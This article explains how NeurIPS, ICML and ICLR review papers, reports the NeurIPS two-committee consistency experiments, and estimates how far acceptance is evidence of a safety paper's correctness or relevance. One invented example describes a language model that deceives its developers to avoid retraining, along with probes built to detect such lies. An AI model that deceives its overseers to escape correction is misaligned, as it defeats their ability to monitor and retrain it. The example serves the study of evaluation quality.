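# Conference acceptance as evidence of AI safety research quality

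## How a paper is accepted, and what acceptance could be evidence of

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each now receives about 20,000 or more papers a year, has other researchers review them, and publishes roughly a quarter. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, submit many of their papers to the same conferences, where they compete with papers on every other machine learning topic.

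Acceptance here means a decision to publish a paper in a conference's main proceedings. Many readers take it as a sign that a paper is good. Whether this is justified depends on what reviewers look at, how consistently they decide, and what the reader means by "good".

### From submission to decision

Suppose a team trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to tell the model's lies from its honest answers. They report 95% accuracy on a test set and submit the paper to NeurIPS 2026, which set a deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September.

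NeurIPS (2026) limits main-track papers to nine pages of main text, with proofs and experimental details in appendices. The authors complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. They also remove their names from the paper because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Under the *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers and area chairs but not from the more senior people above them. The authors also choose a contribution type: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. NeurIPS expects most papers to fall under General.

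The paper then goes to three or four reviewers. ICML (2026) has a similar process, in which area chairs check that each paper has four qualified reviewers and gets at least three good-quality reviews. Many of these reviewers have also submitted papers, since ICML requires qualified authors to review.

Each reviewer writes an assessment and fills in a form, which at NeurIPS includes ratings from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICML has the same four ratings but calls the first two soundness and presentation. Soundness covers whether the evidence supports the claims, including whether proofs are correct, experiments are well designed and methods are appropriate. A clear paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results. Significance depends on whether other people are likely to use the work or build on it. Originality can come from a new method or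 a new insight into an old one.

The reviewer then gives an overall score from 1 to 6. NeurIPS defines a 5 ("accept") as a technically solid paper with high potential value to at least one sub-area of AI. A 4 is a borderline accept and a 3 a borderline reject, and NeurIPS describes both as technically solid. A reviewer can therefore vote against the probe paper because its evaluation is thin, without having found an error in it. A paper with outright technical flaws should get a 2. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and a reviewer who did not carefully check the mathematics and other details can still give a 3 ("fairly confident").

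An area chair, a researcher who handles a batch of papers, reads the reviews and is supposed to know the paper too. In 2026 NeurIPS began having area chairs write a first summary judgement, or meta-review, before the authors reply. For the probe paper, the area chair might point out that the team has not compared its probe with an existing method (a baseline) and that some test questions may overlap with the training questions. The authors can reply with at most 10,000 characters per review. They can report new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission.

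The reviewers, area chair and authors then discuss the paper, after which the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. The area chair recommends a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair, who tries to keep standards consistent across about ten area chairs. Senior area chairs then discuss the proposed decisions with the program chairs, who run the process. The reviewers, area chair and senior area chair for a paper make up its committee.

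Acceptance depends on the area chair's judgement as well as the average reviewer score. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers tell area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS program chairs describe area chairs who won acceptance for papers their reviewers disliked, and others who got highly rated papers rejected after finding serious problems that reviewers had missed. Area chairs rarely overrule a unanimous set of reviewers, though, and at NeurIPS an area chair who wants to do so must give the authors a justification as thorough as a full review.

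ICML tells its area chairs that a paper should be accepted if it is technically sound, well written, not redundant with earlier work, and useful to at least some fraction of the ICML community. This is a fairly modest bar, since a committee can accept a paper without believing that its result is major.

### Why conferences, and what else carries their name

In many sciences, researchers present work in progress at conferences, and organisers select talks from short abstracts. Journals do the serious reviewing. In computer science, conferences review full papers, and researchers often regard them as equal to journals or more prestigious. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that these conferences are a terminal publication venue, meaning that a paper can be published there without ever going to a journal.

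A journal editor can send a paper back for revision and then reconsider it, but a conference committee has to decide on the current version by a fixed date. That date is about 13 weeks after the deadline at ICML 2026 and 20 weeks after it at NeurIPS 2026. A rejection therefore often means that the paper wasn't acceptable in its current form, and ICML's rejection template includes an optional line inviting the authors to revise and resubmit elsewhere.

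The field also has journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the *Annals of Statistics*, which accept papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS gave 88 papers from these journals a place at its 2026 meeting (NeurIPS, 2026). Their authors can truthfully say they presented at NeurIPS, but the journals reviewed the papers.

Workshops cause more confusion. These are one-day meetings attached to the conference, each on a narrow theme. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026, but this rate applies to the workshops and not to the papers in them, so it isn't comparable to the main track's acceptance rate. Each workshop issues its own call for papers. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines expect main-track papers to support their claims strongly, while the ideas in workshop papers may be only partly supported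 or still in progress. Authors can present a paper at a non-archival workshop (one that does not formally publish its papers) and submit it to the main track later, so a workshop acceptance often comes at an early stage of a project.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without review by a committee. NeurIPS permits preprints of papers under review, even with the authors' names on them, and tells reviewers not to look for them. The same document may therefore be a preprint and, a few months later, an accepted paper. A reader who finds only the preprint cannot tell whether a committee has accepted the paper, rejected it or never seen it.

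### How selective the conferences are

The NeurIPS program chairs report accepting 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to the 2025 main track. Kim and colleagues give totals for ICML 2026 that combine the main track with a much smaller track for position papers, which argue for a view. ICLR published its 2026 figures in enough detail to show how much the acceptance rate depends on the denominator.

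| Conference | Papers counted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 valid submissions | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2026, both tracks | 24,661 submissions | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 valid submissions | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICLR 2026 | 13,763 papers that reached a decision | 5,355 | 38.9% |

The gap between the last two rows comes mostly from withdrawals. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, and the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking the rules. (These parts add up to 59 more than the stated total, too few to affect either rate.) ICLR gives its 27.4% acceptance rate right after its count of decisions, but the figure is correct only as a share of all valid submissions.

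Both rates are correct. Someone who knows only that a team submitted a paper to ICLR 2026 should start from about 27%, while the rate for papers that stayed in review until the final decision is 39%. The higher rate makes ICLR look much less selective than ICML because ICML's rate includes withdrawn papers in the denominator. The two conferences are nearly equally selective when their rates are calculated the same way.

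Acceptance rates can differ more between tracks at one conference than between conferences. The NeurIPS position paper track received nearly 700 submissions in 2025, its first year, and NeurIPS (2025) counted 496 of them as viable after withdrawals and initial checks. The track accepted 40, or about 8% of the viable submissions.

The volume of papers also limits how much attention each can get. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. NeurIPS 2025 had 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 papers per area chair and 108 per senior area chair. The program chairs acknowledged that such growth makes review noisier, partly because they had to recruit many first-time area chairs.

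A low acceptance rate does not show that a conference accepts the right papers, since a lottery could also accept only 25% of submissions.

### Three things called quality

People who say that acceptance shows a paper's quality may mean that the paper is correct, important or relevant. A paper is correct if its proofs, data and experiments support its claims. Its importance is how much the result, if correct, changes what others know or do. Relevance applies to safety papers in particular. A safety paper usually invokes a threat model, which describes what could go wrong, how it could happen, and what an attacker or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) can do. The paper is relevant if its setting and measurements bear on that threat model.

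The invented probe paper can have the first property and lack the other two. Suppose the training and test questions are properly separate and anyone who reruns the code gets 95% again, so the paper is correct. But an older, simpler probe reaches 94% on the same test, so nobody has much reason to change what they do. The introduction is about a model that deceives its developers to avoid being retrained, but every lie in the test set is one the researchers instructed the model to tell. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probe would catch a lie that nobody asked for.

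A paper can also be relevant, and important in the sense defined above, but incorrect. For example, a second team might study lies that a model tells without being instructed to, and report a detector so good that AI companies would change how they monitor their systems. The paper would be incorrect if the team had accidentally put copies of the test examples into the training data.

The review forms cover these properties unevenly. Correctness has its own rating, and ICML instructs reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, since a paper of modest impact can be entirely sound. Importance corresponds roughly to significance. Relevance has no rating of its own. ICML reviewers do consider, under significance, whether a paper addresses an important or relevant problem, but the probe paper would do well there because deception by AI systems is an important problem. Its weakness is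 the link between that problem and the test set. The NeurIPS guidelines for Use-Inspired papers come closest to covering relevance, since they ask reviewers to consider whether the use case is real and whether the methods and metrics fit it. However, authors pick the contribution type, and a safety paper filed under General does not have to meet those criteria. A good reviewer may still question the paper's relevance in the written comments.

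The decision to accept or reject a paper combines all of this with clarity and originality. A reader can't tell from the decision alone which ratings got a paper accepted. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, so a reader can look this up, but the reviews of rejected papers become public only if the authors choose.

### Reliability, validity and the likelihood ratio

Reliability is how much two independent committees agree about the same paper. Validity is how well the decision tracks the property the reader cares about, such as correctness. Conference organisers have measured reliability directly by giving the same papers to two committees. Validity is harder to measure because doing so requires a separate way of finding out which papers were correct, important or relevant.

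High reliability does not guarantee validity. Two committees that both favour polished writing would often agree, but their agreement would be little evidence of whether the experiments were sound. Low reliability does limit validity, because when one committee accepts a paper and another rejects it, at most one decision matches the truth about any given property. Committees that disagree often must therefore also be wrong often.

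The likelihood ratio turns validity into a number that a reader can use. It is how many times likelier an outcome is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds of the claim:

odds after the decision = odds before the decision × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 60 of 100 submitted papers have a correct main result, and committees accept 30% of the correct papers and 15% of the incorrect ones. Before the decision, the odds that a given paper is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 30/15 = 2, which doubles the odds to 3, a probability of 75%. Counting papers gives the same answer, since committees accept 18 correct papers and 6 incorrect ones, and 18 out of 24 is 75%.

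A rejection changes the odds less in this example because committees reject most papers, whether correct (70%) or incorrect (85%). The likelihood ratio is about 0.82, so a rejection lowers the probability of correctness only from 60% to 55%. The overall acceptance rate in the example is 24%, close to that of NeurIPS 2025.

Acceptance has a separate likelihood ratio for each claim about a paper. The same committees might accept 24% of papers whose experiments bear on the paper's own threat model and 24% of papers whose experiments do not. The likelihood ratio for relevance would then be 1, so an acceptance would not change a reader's odds that the paper is relevant, even though it doubled the odds that the paper is correct.

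## How often a second committee would decide otherwise

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured the reliability of its review by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of these submissions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two groups at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the necessary expertise. Submitters answered two separate sets of reviews for each paper. Four papers dropped out, which left 166 with two decisions.

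| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

Most of the agreement in the table comes from the 101 papers that both committees rejected, so someone reading an accepted paper needs the flip rate instead. This is the share of accepted papers that a second, independent committee would reject. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and committee 2 rejected 21 of them. Committee 2 accepted 44, and committee 1 rejected 22 of them. The flip rate is therefore 43 out of 87 acceptances, or 49%. Random decisions would have given about 75%.

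Some early accounts put the flip rate higher. Price (2014) arrived at 57% in *The NIPS Experiment* (NIPS was the conference's name at the time) by assuming that each committee had accepted its target of 22.5%, which would be 37 or 38 papers. The committees actually accepted 43 and 44. John Langford put the rate at about 60% in a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

Even the corrected figure is rough, because it is based on fewer than 45 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the uncertainty implies that the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%. Unlike the reviewers, the area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment and may have treated those papers a little more generously.

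### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and researchers often complained that review had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment that year as program chairs, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They duplicated each selected paper and gave the two copies to different reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. This time they told nobody on the committees, and the submitting authors found out just before they received their reviews.

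After early withdrawals and rejections for breaking the rules, 882 duplicated papers remained. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, an average rate of 22.7%. Random decisions at that rate would produce one acceptance and one rejection, in either order, for 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The actual committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

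| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances the other committee reversed (flip rate) | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Acceptances the other committee repeated | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Rejections the other committee reversed | 17.5% | 14.9% |

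The figure 50.6% appears in accounts of both experiments but measures opposite outcomes. In 2014 it is the share of acceptances that the other committee repeated (44 of 87), and in 2021 it is the flip rate, the share that the other committee reversed (203 of 401). The flip rate therefore rose from 49.4% to 50.6%, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in the 2014 figure. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew.

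Rejected papers had a modest chance of acceptance by a second committee. The 2021 committees issued 1,363 rejections, and in 203 of those cases (14.9%) the other committee accepted the paper. The rejection total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, which Beygelzimer and colleagues treat as rejected by both committees. Without those papers, the chance rises to 18%. Even 14.9% is not far below the 22.7% chance that an average paper in the experiment had with either committee.

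### Orals and spotlights

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers only as posters and selects a few for spotlights or, more rarely, oral presentations. Committees agreed much less about these selections than about which papers to accept. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 papers for an oral or a spotlight and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The area chairs had also marked which of their decisions they would be happy to move up or down. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to work out how consistent decisions would have been if the conference had been stricter or more generous.

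| What counts as acceptance | Share accepted | Flip rate | Flip rate if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| Actual acceptances, minus posters marked as movable down | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Actual acceptances, plus rejections marked as movable up | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

Part of the pattern would appear with any two noisy rankings. They will share a smaller fraction of their top 3% than of their top 25%, because a small error is enough to push a paper off a short list. This explains why the random column rises too. But the real committees also lose most of their advantage over chance at the top.

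One reason two committees choose such different orals and spotlights is that chairs consider more than reviewers' scores, including whether a paper will interest a broad audience. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) infer from the 2021 results that choosing these papers by average reviewer score alone would have led the second committee to reproduce about a quarter of the first's list. The chairs' actual choices reproduced about 11%.

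The 2021 counts give little evidence that highlighted papers are more likely than ordinary posters to be accepted by a second committee. Across both lists, the other committee accepted 28 of the 54 highlighted papers in some form (52%), compared with 49% of the ordinary posters. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that the other committee rejected more than half of the spotlights (13 of 25 on one side and 13 of 23 on the other). The other committee accepted all six orals, though only as posters, and six papers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

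### Why the committees split

After the conference announced its decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues contacted the area chairs and senior area chairs of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They showed the chairs what the other committee had written and asked what had happened. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, but heard from both committees for only 18. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

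Some chairs said that one committee had felt more generous or more excited about a borderline paper. Others said the committees disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how much its limitations mattered. For some papers, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method, or very similar earlier work.

Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how common such missed problems were, but fatal flaws that only one committee caught explain very few of the 203 splits. The conference accepted any paper that one committee had accepted, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, meaning an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected only four papers under this rule. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers on conditions.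 Lesser errors may explain many more of the splits.

The survey answers may also make the splits look milder than they were, because the chairs gave them after learning that another committee had disagreed. The marks that area chairs made at decision time are better evidence. If a rejection and a poster acceptance count as agreement whenever a chair had marked the decision as movable toward the other committee's, the share of split papers falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The marks thus account for about 60 of the 203 splits, leaving about 140. A few marks were out of date because some chairs changed a decision without changing the mark. In 24 cases, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection.

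The authors' behaviour is the experiment's main weakness. The chairs asked them to treat the two sets of reviews independently, but some said they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with better scores. In 50 cases the authors commented on that copy alone. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so this cannot have caused many split decisions. Authors who replied to both sets of reviews but put less effort into one may have caused others. Such uneven effort could also explain why the committees in the experiment accepted 22.7% of their papers on average, compared with 25.8% for other papers at the same stage.

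### How much of a score is one reviewer's opinion

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in the 2014 scores. They modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper:

score = shared quality + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion

They fitted this to about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale. Shared quality had a variance of 1.28, leniency 0.24 and individual opinion 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was therefore subjective, meaning that other reviewers of the same paper did not share it. This half can include both legitimate differences in expertise or taste and misreading, which the model can't separate.

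One half is probably too low. Cortes and Lawrence say their model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the two committees' scores, close to the 0.55 they observed (where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). But 0.50 is the model's prediction for two individual reviewers, while the observed 0.55 compares averages of about three reviews each. Averaging should cancel much of the individual opinion, so the model should predict a correlation of about 0.75 between the committees.

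Arbuzov and colleagues worked backwards from the observed 0.55 and found that the noise in a single review would have to be 2.45 times as large as the variation in shared quality, which would mean that about 70% of the variation in individual scores is particular to the reviewer. Their version predicts that a second committee would repeat 50.5% of acceptances, almost exactly as in both experiments, whereas Cortes and Lawrence's simulation predicts a little over 60%. A likely reason for the difference is that reviewers on the same committee talk to each other and adjust their scores, which makes opinions from one discussion look like a quality of the paper.

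More recent data from a wider set of fields also show weak agreement between individual reviewers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences as a benchmark for automated judges. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a different reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

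### An estimate for ICLR, 2017 to 2025

Arbuzov and colleagues count 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2021. No one has repeated the two-committee experiment at that scale. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead tries to estimate disagreement from the public records of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. ICLR publishes the scores and decisions of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

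Huang first fits a statistical model that separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper. The model is fitted separately for each year because ICLR changed its rating scale several times. Huang then fits a second model to 28,476 actual decisions to estimate how the average score and the spread of scores relate to acceptance. To simulate two new committees for each paper, Huang draws new scores from the first model, turns them into decisions with the second, and counts how often the two committees differ.

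With ICLR's typical number of reviewers (three up to 2020 and four from 2021), the simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25% of papers in every year. In 2025 they disagree on 24%, and the flip rate is 34%. This flip rate is lower than at NeurIPS partly because Huang leaves out withdrawn papers. ICLR accepts around 40% of the remaining papers, so a similar rate of disagreement is divided by a much higher acceptance rate.

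Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement, even though submissions grew 24-fold. With the actual number of reviewers, disagreement rises by a statistically insignificant 0.25 percentage points a year. The move from three reviewers to four could be masking a steeper rise. When Huang holds the simulated committees at two reviewers, disagreement rises by 0.62 points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappears when the simulation includes withdrawn papers. By 2025 authors were withdrawing about a quarter of submissions, mostly ones with low scores, so the papers left for a decision were more contestable. Huang calculates that with nine yearly data points the test could reliably detect only a trend of about 0.6 points a year or more, so ICLR decisions could have slowly become less stable without the test detecting it.

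The method also failed its most important check. Huang took the model for ICLR 2021, adjusted it to the NeurIPS acceptance rate, and compared its predictions with the results of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Excluding the 118 withdrawn papers, the NeurIPS committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Most NeurIPS papers that year seem to have had four reviewers. The method predicts only 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p ≈ 0.008). It predicts 24.0% with three reviewers, which is compatible with the experiment.

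Huang suggests that the simulated committees agree too much because the public scores date from after discussion had brought the reviewers closer together. The simulation also applies a fixed cutoff, whereas real area chairs use their judgement. When Huang adds randomness to this step, the prediction rises to 25.7%, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

If the same problem affects other years, the real level of disagreement at ICLR is probably a few percentage points above Huang's 20 to 25%. Huang does not draw this conclusion, because the two conferences differ in ways that could push the error in either direction. A version of the model with much noisier reviewers also passes the check. Huang chose several parts of the analysis, including the four-reviewer comparison, after seeing results. The NeurIPS experiments remain the better evidence, and Huang's work mainly makes it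 less likely that their results were peculiar to one conference or that disagreement has become much worse since.

### Where committees agree

A flip rate of one half would be less troubling if committees reliably rejected bad papers and were erratic only about decent ones. Price offered a rule of thumb in which every committee rejects the poorer half of submissions and flips a coin for each of the others. This would give a 25% acceptance rate, splits on 25% of papers and a flip rate of 50%, very close to what NeurIPS found. But Price showed that the early 2014 figures could also fit an opposite pattern, in which 7% of papers are certain to get in and all the others face a lottery. Distinguishing these patterns requires evidence about how strongly each committee felt, because both can produce similar numbers of splits.

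In a smaller experiment at the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), a theoretical computer science conference, two 12-person committees each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track (Bast, 2018, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*). A later article in Communications of the ACM, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, reports that one committee clearly rejected 20 papers and the other 17. A paper was clearly rejected if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and none gave it a positive one. Neither committee considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected.

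The ESA committees agreed much less about strong papers. Nine papers received the top score from every reviewer on one committee, and the other committee rejected four of them. Bast found no natural cutoff above the clear rejections. These numbers are uncertain because they come from only 51 papers. Bast thinks they probably overstate how consistent review is at larger conferences, since ESA is a close-knit community and Bast took unusual care to follow up with unresponsive reviewers.

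In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained AI models to predict ICLR decisions from anonymised papers, without the reviews. Their best model was right 68% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Here too, decisions were more predictable at the extremes. The model did well on papers that reviewers had rated very low or very high, but little better than chance on those in the middle. The researchers estimate from the 2021 experiment that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time on such a set, because the committees are inconsistent.

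In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of NeurIPS, acceptance is uncertain for a wide middle range of papers. A paper in the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance, and one in the top 0.5% has a 98% chance. Papers ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% have a 51% chance, though all of them would get in if review were perfectly consistent. About one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half. These figures are computed on the assumption that quality follows a bell curve. Quality in the model means only what reviewers' judgements have in common, so a prejudice that every reviewer shared would count as quality.

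The defence of review is therefore fairly convincing for clearly weak papers. It explains the disagreements between committees less well, because area chairs had marked less than a third of the 2021 disagreements as close calls, and because most accepted papers seem to fall in the contested middle.

More consistency would not always be an improvement, since committees can agree and still be wrong. Lawrence concludes in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. A paper rejected because it drew unsympathetic reviewers may be accepted at the next conference, but if every committee shares the same mistaken view of that kind of paper, it will be rejected everywhere.

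## From a decision to a change in belief

To judge how far to trust an accepted paper, a reader needs the likelihood ratio, not just the flip rate of one half. The NeurIPS experiments did not measure this ratio because nobody sorted the papers by correctness, importance or relevance. The illustration below takes most of its numbers from the experiments and uses a few invented ones for the rest. It shows how the numbers combine and roughly how large the effects could be, but the results are not estimates for any actual paper.

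### Two kinds of paper

Suppose a quarter of submissions are "favoured", meaning only that a typical committee is more likely to accept them, whether because of sound experiments, polished writing or a fashionable topic. Let *a* be the chance that a committee accepts a favoured paper and *b* the chance that it accepts any other paper.

The 2021 experiment gives two facts about *a* and *b*. Beygelzimer and colleagues report 401 acceptances in 1,764 decisions (22.73%), and both committees accepted 99 of the 882 papers (11.22%). If the two committees decide independently about papers of the same kind, the chance that both accept a favoured paper is *a* × *a*. This gives two equations:

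0.25*a* + 0.75*b* = 0.2273

0.25*a*² + 0.75*b*² = 0.1122

The second equation separates the two kinds. If every paper had the same 22.73% chance, only 5.2% of papers would be accepted by both committees. The actual share was more than twice that, so some papers must have had much better chances than others.

Rearranging the first equation gives *b* = 0.3031 − *a*/3. Substituting this into the second gives a quadratic in *a* whose only positive root is 0.654, so *b* = 0.085. Committees therefore accept about 65% of favoured papers and 8.5% of the others, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.654/0.085, or about 7.7.

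Before the decision, the odds that a paper is favoured are 1 to 3. Acceptance multiplies them by 7.7, which raises the probability from 25% to 72%. The likelihood ratio for rejection is 0.346/0.915, or about 0.38, which lowers the probability to 11%. In a batch of 1,000 submissions, committees would accept 163 of the 250 favoured papers and 64 of the 750 others, so 72% of the 227 accepted papers would be favoured.

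This calculation counts the 118 withdrawn papers as rejections. Without them, the acceptance rate is 26.2%, and 13.0% of papers were accepted by both committees. If a quarter of the remaining papers are favoured, their chance of acceptance becomes 69% and that of the others 12%, and the ratio falls to 5.7.

Other versions of the data give similar answers. The 2014 experiment, with the same assumed quarter, gives chances of 70% and 12%, a ratio of 6.0. For the 2021 experiment, Huang calculates that a second committee could plausibly repeat between 43.2% and 55.2% of acceptances. With the overall acceptance rate held fixed, that range corresponds to ratios between 5.8 and 9.9.

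### What the data leave open

The assumption that a quarter of papers are favoured matters more than the sampling error. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so other shares fit the data equally well.

| Assumed share favoured | Chance if favoured | Chance if not | Ratio for acceptance | Probability favoured after acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 14.5% | 6.6 | 42% | 0.4% |
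| 25% | 65% | 8.5% | 7.7 | 72% | 11% |
| 40% | 53% | 2.6% | 20 | 93% | 24% |

The share of favoured papers must be between about 9% and 46%. Below that range, favoured papers would need an acceptance chance above 100%, and above it, the other papers would need a negative one. These limits correspond to the two patterns that Price found compatible with the early 2014 figures. At the lower limit, favoured papers are always accepted and the others have about a 15% chance. At the upper limit, committees always reject 54% of papers and accept about half of the rest at random.

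François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, fitted the coin-flip version to the 2014 experiment and estimated that 56% of submissions met basic quality criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 83%. François used an early flip rate of 60%, which explains part of the gap between 56% and 46%. With the corrected 2014 counts, the same method gives 52%. Adding a small group of papers that every committee accepts improved the fit by a margin that François called "barely worth mentioning".

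Given the data, the ratio is at least about 6.5 for every possible share of favoured papers, and it reaches that minimum when the share is 13%. It has no upper limit, because at 46%, the highest possible share, only favoured papers are accepted, so an acceptance proves that a paper is favoured.

Two kinds of paper are too few. Raffel, in *Throwback Thursday*, suggests that some papers are clearly bad, some are clearly outstanding, and the rest fall in a "messy middle" where acceptance is close to a coin flip. If 5% of the 2021 submissions were certain to get in, the same two equations imply that 44% were certain to be rejected and that the remaining 51% had a 35% chance each. An acceptance would then show that a paper was not clearly bad. It would be weaker evidence that the paper was outstanding rather than in the middle, because outstanding papers would be only 2.8 times as likely to get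 in, and 78% of accepted papers would come from the middle.

Another option is to model quality as a bell curve, as Arbuzov and colleagues do in their simulation. Fitting such a curve to the two 2021 figures gives papers in the top quarter a 60% chance of acceptance and all others 10%, for a ratio of 5.7. The two-kind model's result therefore seems about right, though perhaps a little high, for a question like "is this paper in the top quarter by committees' standards?"

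### From "favoured" to "relevant"

Most readers want to know whether a paper is correct, important or relevant, rather than whether it is the kind that committees like. Inferring this from acceptance takes two steps, which legal scholars call cascaded inference. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, give the example of a witness of imperfect credibility who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. A court has to judge how likely it is that the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there bears on guilt. Similarly, acceptance is fairly good evidence that committees favour a paper, but a paper they favour may not be relevant.

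Suppose that 35% of relevant papers and 20% of other papers are favoured. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with a quarter of all papers being favoured if one paper in three is relevant. The chances of acceptance are then:

relevant papers: 0.35 × 0.654 + 0.65 × 0.085 = 0.284

other papers: 0.20 × 0.654 + 0.80 × 0.085 = 0.199

The likelihood ratio for relevance is 0.284/0.199, or about 1.4. Acceptance raises the probability that the paper is relevant from 33% to 42%, and rejection lowers it to 31%. Acceptance has a much larger effect on the probability of "favoured", which it nearly triples.

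More reliable reviewing would not help much. If committees accepted every favoured paper and no others, the flip rate would be zero and readers could be certain that an accepted paper was favoured. But 20% of the papers that aren't relevant are favoured, compared with 35% of relevant ones, so the ratio for relevance would be only 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. Acceptance would raise the probability of relevance to 47% instead of 42%, and rejection would lower it to 29% instead of 31%. More consistent reviewing can't take the ratio above 1.75 as long as relevance affects the decision only by making a paper more likely to be favoured.

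In Communications of the ACM, John Langford described the extreme case of a conference that accepts every paper whose file has a digital fingerprint ending in two zeros. A second committee applying the same rule would always agree with the first, but the ratio for relevance would be 1, so acceptance would not be evidence that a paper is relevant.

Uncertainty about the first link also matters less when the second is weak. The ratio for "favoured" was 6.6 if 10% of papers are favoured and 20 if 40% are. If favoured papers are 1.75 times as common among relevant papers as among others in both cases, the ratios for relevance are only 1.2 and 1.6.

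Reliability would matter more if the link were stronger. Suppose instead that half of all papers are correct, and that committees favour 45% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. Acceptance would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 for correctness, raising the probability that a paper is correct from 50% to 75%. Perfectly consistent committees would raise it to 90%. Whether making review more consistent would be worth the effort for readers therefore depends on which property they care about and how closely committees' tastes correlate with it.

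### Papers submitted more than once

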